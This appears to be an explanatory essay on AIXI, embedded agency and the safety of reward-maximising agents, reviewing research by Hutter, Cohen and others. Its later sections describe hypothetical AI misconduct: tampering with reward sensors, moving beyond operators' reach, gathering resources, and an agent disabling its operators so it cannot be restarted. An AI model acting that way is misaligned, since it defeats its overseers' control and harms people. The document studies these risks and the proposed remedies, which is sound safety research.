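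AIXI's definition supports Hutter's position on embodiment. The agent's observations can be camera images and its actions can be motor commands, so a body is just the nearest part of the environment. Language models have since learned from text to answer many questions about stacked objects, which counts against a strict need for a body, though the people who wrote the text had bodies.

### An agent outside its own world

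The other objection is much harder to answer, and Hutter has spent part of the last few years on it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change the player. A real AI system is a computer inside the world, and the world can damage it, alter it or switch it off. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant made the term "embedded agency" standard for the problem of describing agents that are part of their world.

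Critics often illustrate the gap with the anvil problem, in which an AIXI robot might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. The AIXI formula takes a maximum over actions at every step up to the horizon, so it assumes that AIXI will still be there to choose. AIXI can still take some account of the danger, because its hypotheses include programs in which a falling anvil leads to zero reward forever, whatever the agent does. But it has never been destroyed, so its history also fits programs in which anvils crush everything except AIXI. If it has seen anvils crush other robots, and a knock has blurred its own camera, the program without that exception may well be shorter. That depends on U, though, and nothing guarantees that AIXI will learn of the danger in time.

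A deeper version of the objection doesn't depend on anvils:

1. AIXI's guarantees require the true environment to be among its hypotheses.
2. All its hypotheses are programs.
3. No program can compute AIXI's behaviour.
4. So if the world contains AIXI's own decision process, or another AIXI, the truth is not among the hypotheses and the guarantees lapse.

The embodiment objection therefore relies on AIXI's incomputability, but making the agent computable doesn't easily avoid the problem. An agent that plans over a whole class of models usually does more computation than any model in the class, so, like AIXI, it can't be included in its own model class.

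### Putting the agent back in

In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed the most radical remedy, a "space-time embedded" model. In its extreme version, the agent is only a string of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this version captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

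Wyeth and Hutter also examine a more modest change. Their "joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's prior to actions and observations together, so it predicts its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. They show that this can fail even in a simple world where the reward repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some incomputable sequence of actions, the agent never reliably learns the copying rule, though joint AIXI might never take those actions. The failure may also be avoidable. Solomonoff's prior assigns some probability to the sequence ending, and an agent that redistributes this probability among the real continuations learns every deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this works in random environments but haven't settled the question.

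Reflective oracles address the underlying problem that programs can't always predict each other. If program A simulates B while B simulates A, neither finishes. A program might also predict its own output and then return the opposite. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output of programs that may themselves use the device. The device avoids the paradox by answering at random in borderline cases. Suppose a program queries the device on whether the program itself will return 1 with a probability above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the device answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

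The grain of truth problem arises when each agent's best policy falls outside the other's hypotheses. Adding the missing policy to one agent's hypotheses doesn't help, because it changes that agent's beliefs and so its best policy, which must then be added to the other's hypotheses, and so on. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solve this by letting every hypothesis use the same reflective oracle. The resulting class of hypotheses is large enough to contain the agents that reason about it, so each agent can model others of equal power.

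Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so reflective AIXI has a better computability result than any proved for AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. They say its serious limitation is that it still has unbounded computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and others introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy. It predicts what it will do later, then chooses the next action that looks best given that prediction. Catt and colleagues showed that it converges to AIXI if its true policy is among the policies it considers, but they didn't show that this condition could be met. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor gave a class of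 policies that meets it, again using reflective oracles.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that Self-AIXI can still fail to converge to AIXI for some universal machine and some computable environment, even though the truth is among its hypotheses. The proof builds on the dogmatic priors that Leike and Hutter used against AIXI ten years earlier. Self-AIXI also keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the world, so it still doesn't treat itself as part of the world.

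For the embedded agents in the same paper, each hypothesis is a whole universe that generates both the agent's actions and everything it observes. The agent's actions are therefore evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In standard game theory, a player should defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

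Ockham's razor encourages this kind of reasoning. Suppose two 1,000-bit programs, one describing the agent and the other its opponent, share 900 bits. Describing a universe that contains both then takes about 1,100 bits instead of 2,000, so that universe gets a far higher prior. The paper proves that Solomonoff's prior links agent and environment in this way whichever universal machine defines it.

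The anvil is still a problem. The fully planning version of this agent replaces its predictions of its own later actions with whatever actions would be best, so it still plans as if it will be free to choose them. A version that plans only a few steps and predicts the rest could, in principle, foresee that it will do nothing after the anvil falls. But agents that plan a fixed number of steps can fail to converge. Letting the number of steps grow without limit restores a convergence result, but the agent then plans ever further ahead as if nothing could stop it from acting.

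## What does AIXI imply about the safety of superintelligence?

Most of Hutter's Sydney keynote was about how an agent like AIXI could do harm while working as designed. The central case is wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward signal or its observations instead of doing the intended task. AIXI has to learn what produces its reward, and nothing in its formula ties that reward to the task.

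### Why a reward maximiser would tamper with its reward

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagined an agent modelled on AIXI with a "delusion box" that lets it change its own inputs however it likes. The box lets the agent receive a reward of 1 at every step, which is more than it would average otherwise, so a reward maximiser that knows about the box will use it. One listener's account of the keynote calls this result a theorem, but *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes Ring and Orseau's arguments as formally written but not complete proofs. The software demo *AIXIjs* (2017) illustrates the same point in a small grid world, where one tile lets the agent alter its sensors to always show a reward of about 10^16.

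Both set-ups give the agent the means to cheat. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would find the means by itself. Michael Cohen explained their main example in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that truly measures how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits both a "distal" model, in which the reward is the number on the box, and a "proximal" model, in which the reward is the number the camera sees.

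The agent can test which model is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward will be 1 whatever the box displays, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees. Operators could press a button to tell the agent that such rewards don't count, but the data would also fit a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button.

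The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen restates in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and probably acts rationally on them.
3. It probably doesn't start with a large bias towards the distal model.
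4. Testing the two models against each other looks cheap under both.
5. If people can't conceive of a theoretical argument that rules out some feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the test with the paper, and the last two to the agent taking control. The third fails for a program that only plays chess. "Winning brings reward" is far simpler than a model of the Earth with a computer on it that simulates chess games, so the program would never test the second idea. An agent that works in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. The fifth assumption is the most open to doubt, because it treats people's failure to find an obstacle as evidence that there isn't one. Cohen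 nevertheless gives careless developers at most a 10 per cent chance of being lucky enough that at least one assumption fails for every dangerously advanced agent they run.

Hutter conjectured that a wireheading agent would go on protecting itself and gathering resources, and he invited PhD students to prove or disprove this. An agent with maximum reward might seem to have no further use for the world, and one listener to the keynote suggested that it would reduce itself to a loop that needs almost no resources, in effect switching itself off.

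Cohen's reasoning on the podcast supports Hutter. An agent that only hacked its reward would risk its operators noticing and shutting it down, so it must first put itself beyond their reach. Even then, a comet might hit it. If a defence against comets raises its chance of keeping maximum reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, the agent builds the defence, because its calculation doesn't penalise effort. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* says such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. All this depends on a long horizon, because an agent that counts only the rewards it will receive before midnight gains nothing from a defence against next year's comet.

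### Optimising less, and keeping the same goals

Most of the designs Hutter discussed in the keynote either break one of the six assumptions or change what the agent gains by tampering, but each has a drawback.

The first is to optimise less hard, with some randomness. A quantiliser, a design by Jessica Taylor, picks at random from, for example, the top tenth of the actions that a person might take, instead of taking the best action it can find. This makes each action at most ten times as likely as it is for the person, so a disaster that the person would cause with a probability of one in a million has a probability of at most one in 100,000. But the agent can only do things that people already do, and Cohen's essay raises the worry that this severely limits its ability.

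Another approach is to remove the incentive to change goals. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers an agent that replaces the program computing its reward with one that always returns the maximum. To prevent this, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose "current-RF optimisation" in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The agent judges every plan by its current reward function (RF). If a factory robot's current function counts correctly assembled parts, a plan to rewrite the function and assemble nothing scores 0, so the robot has no reason to rewrite it.

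The robot could still hold a photograph of finished parts in front of its camera. Cohen's essay objects that the proposed solution to this kind of tampering works only if the agent knows its environment from the start, and nobody can write out a perfect model of the real world. Cohen also thinks that current-RF optimisation solves a problem that does not exist, because an agent that plans with a model and already knows its reward function does not need to model that function as something it could change.

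*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) deals with deceived sensors more directly. The agent treats reward as evidence about what its designers value, and keeps two sets of beliefs, one about the reward it will observe and one about the reward that the true goal would give. For example, a chess agent might not know which positions are wins, only that the reward is either 0 or 1. If it rigs its sensor, it is certain to observe a 1, but it still gives the true goal only a 1/2 chance of awarding a 1, and this mismatch reveals the rigging. The paper proves that an agent has no incentive to wirehead if it may act only where the two sets of beliefs agree. However, its designers must be able to query both sets of beliefs and keep them consistent, which is hard to do with a large neural network.

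### Pessimism with a mentor

Exploration is dangerous even for an agent that never tampers with anything. To be sure of learning the best policy in every environment, an agent must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, therefore leave exploration to a mentor, either a human or a policy that people already trust.

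Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case across those models. Before each action, it also draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, weighted by their probabilities. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor would do better in that draw than the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is 0.

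The main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before, such as a fire in the laboratory. One of the agent's models matches the true world until the first fire and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until something burns, this model fits the evidence as well as the truth does, so experience can't rule it out. If β is high enough to keep the model on the list, the worst case for starting a fire is a reward of 0, and the agent either does something else or calls the mentor. Nobody has to tell the agent what a fire is or that fires are bad. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior used a very similar environment to make AIXI stick to a foolish policy, but here such an environment makes the agent safer.

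With w for the twin's prior weight, the bound is

```
P(the agent never causes the event first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w
```

For a complicated world, w is tiny. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true model gains most of the weight. Suppose this works and describing the fire takes 20 extra bits, which leaves the twin with about a millionth of the weight. A 99 per cent guarantee then requires 1 − β to be at most 0.00000001, so the agent has to plan for the worst case across all but a hundred-millionth of its probability.

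Cohen and Hutter prove that, despite this caution, the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's, while the probability that it calls the mentor goes to 0. The agent can also earn more than the mentor. For example, if choosing heads brings a reward of 1 and choosing tails brings 1/2, and the mentor picks each with equal probability, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

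The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. If curing a disease for the first time is the kind of event it covers, the agent won't do so unless the mentor takes the decisive step, just as it won't start the first fire. Cohen and Hutter still expect the agent to outperform people, because people often miss patterns in their surroundings that are 99 per cent certain to be real. They concede that the agent is tractable only with very simple models. On wireheading, they argue informally that the agent would keep a benign model in which tampering displeases its operators and earns little reward, but they say the matter isn't settled.

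Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar results from a simpler agent. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a large loss, −L. Suppose L is 100 and the agent's familiar routine is worth 0.9 a step. A new scheme has a 99 per cent chance of yielding 1 a step forever and a 1 per cent chance of yielding −100 a step forever. The scheme is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 a step on average, so the agent sticks to its routine. If its best plan is worth −1 or less, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them, with a 10 per cent chance at step 1,000 and a 1 per cent chance at step 1,000,000.

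Cohen and Hutter had proved only a long-run result, while Ebtekar and Cohen also give a rate. Ignoring constants, which may be large, the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on about 10,000 of the first million steps. They also prove that the agent's own planning never triggers an event with a short description before a mentor has triggered it. This does not rule out a disaster that takes a long description, or one that a careless mentor has already caused.

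### Agents without ambition

Limiting the agent's horizon undermines the fourth assumption, because an experiment that takes up much of the time the agent cares about is no longer a small loss. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) address the worry that reinforcement learning gives an agent a reason to gain power so that it can control its own reward. They propose sealing the agent in a box with its human operator. The agent cares only about its reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door, so no plan that works through the outside world can increase that reward in time. In the limit, the agent solves tasks at least as well as a human would.

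Cohen thinks the box also breaks the fifth assumption, since people could prove that the agent can't reach the outside world before the episode ends. He admits in his essay that this would be "a bit of an ordeal to set up properly". The operator could hardly move about, and many tripwires would have to end the episode if anything threatened the box. Cohen doesn't expect many developers to accept this unless the law requires it. The agent also can't run a long project. It gains nothing by giving the operator harmful advice, but it also loses nothing if the harm comes after the door opens.

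### An agent that would rather stop

Hutter has proposed an agent that shuts itself down once it becomes too capable. The idea comes from the fact that the probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, because the programs it uses to model its environment can stop producing output. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it never observes or does anything again. They prove that a reward maximiser behaves as if death were a state with a reward of 0 forever.

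Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change how a reinforcement learner behaves, but it can when the agent can die, because death is still worth 0. Suppose each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, and every step of life brings a reward of −0.1. Living on is worth −0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −0.1 × 10 = −1, so the agent prefers to die. If 1 is added to every reward, living on is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent avoids death. Martin and colleagues prove that if an agent knows its environment and its rewards are all negative, it takes any action that brings certain immediate death. They also prove that it avoids such actions if its rewards are never negative.

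A designer could exploit this by keeping all rewards below zero. While the agent is too weak to shut itself down, it does its tasks well to lose as little reward as possible. Once it is competent enough to shut itself down, it does so, ideally before it has improved itself into a superintelligence. The designer doesn't have to specify a danger threshold, which a clever agent might get around.

Agents that have to learn about their environment are less predictable. Suppose AIXI initially gives equal weight to a safe world and to one with a 1 per cent risk of death at every step. After surviving 500 steps, it puts the odds in favour of the safe world at about 150 to 1 (0.99^500 is roughly 1/150), even if the risky world is the real one. As in the anvil problem, the agent can't learn from its own death, so survival always counts as evidence of safety. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate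 of the risk on the path it takes goes to 0. AIXI can still believe that an untried action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. The shutdown design therefore relies on the agent believing that an off switch it has never used would work.

A commenter in the forum thread *Has anyone reviewed Marcus Hutter’s ASI Safety via suicide?* raised a more serious objection. People built the agent to do a job and want it to keep running, so it may need to overpower them before it can be sure of staying off. Using the numbers above, suppose that if the agent simply shuts down, there is an even chance that its operators immediately restart it and remove the switch. Shutting down is then worth −0.5. If the agent could instead disable the operators in two steps and then stop for good, that would be worth −(0.1 + 0.09) = −0.19, so it would attack them first.

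With these figures, the agent stops peacefully only if the chance of a restart is below 19 per cent, and people who have paid for an expensive machine have good reason to restart it. The commenter also pointed out that a machine that stops at the critical moment does not prevent a competitor from building one that carries on. Hutter is not known to have replied. Martin and colleagues had already conceded that a suicidal agent is a safety risk in itself and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

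### Do trained systems seek reward?

All these results are about agents that, like AIXI, try to maximise reward. In today's reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust a neural network, and the finished network usually receives no reward in use. The alignment researcher Alex Turner concludes that reward shapes what a system does but need not become its goal.

Cohen's essay replies with a thought experiment in which an agent plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to use its first attempts to find out what brings reward in that game and the rest to collect it, which amounts to deliberately pursuing reward. An agent that has learned this strategy would find that it works elsewhere too. Cohen also thinks his opponents rely too much on the fact that people don't live for bursts of dopamine. That would be good evidence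 only if all human goals came from reinforcement, but people are born with many of theirs.

A commenter on *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* answered with the example of a monk, who may know that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuse them because they would change what he cares about. The example shows that an agent can understand reward without wanting it. But a trained agent, unlike the monk, might get its values from a process that selected only for reward. Cohen's video games make it likely that very capable agents can pursue reward when a task calls for it, but they don't show that those agents would abandon the task to seize the source of the reward.

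Researchers who start from AIXI tend to expect real agents to become more like it. In July 2026 Wyeth posted *Announcing AIXI Labs*, which introduces a new safety lab and states its founders' belief that agents which keep learning over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. The founders say that this claim needs more rigour and that they are unsure how closely such agents will resemble AIXI. One argument for the claim is that training covers a huge range of tasks, in all of which reward marks success, so a system that generalises well enough to be dangerous may also learn to pursue reward itself. The argument is weakest where training ends, because a system could have learned to pursue something that merely coincided with reward in training, or could pursue reward only until it saw a chance to act on other goals.

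Experiments haven't settled this. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special kind of reward hacking and notes that demonstrations of it were still limited in November 2025. Ordinary reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in how people score it, was much better documented, but it doesn't show whether the system wants reward. A game-playing program might exploit a bug that inflates its score because it wants reward, or merely because it repeats whatever raised its score in training. An agent that interfered with its reward channel in a way training had never reinforced would be much stronger evidence for the AIXI picture.

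The answer also affects whether the proposed remedies would work. Golden handcuffs restrain an agent because it tries to avoid a reward of −L, and the shutdown design works because the agent tries to escape negative rewards. A system that had come to pursue something other than reward could be unaffected by either incentive, and the theorems would not predict what it does next.
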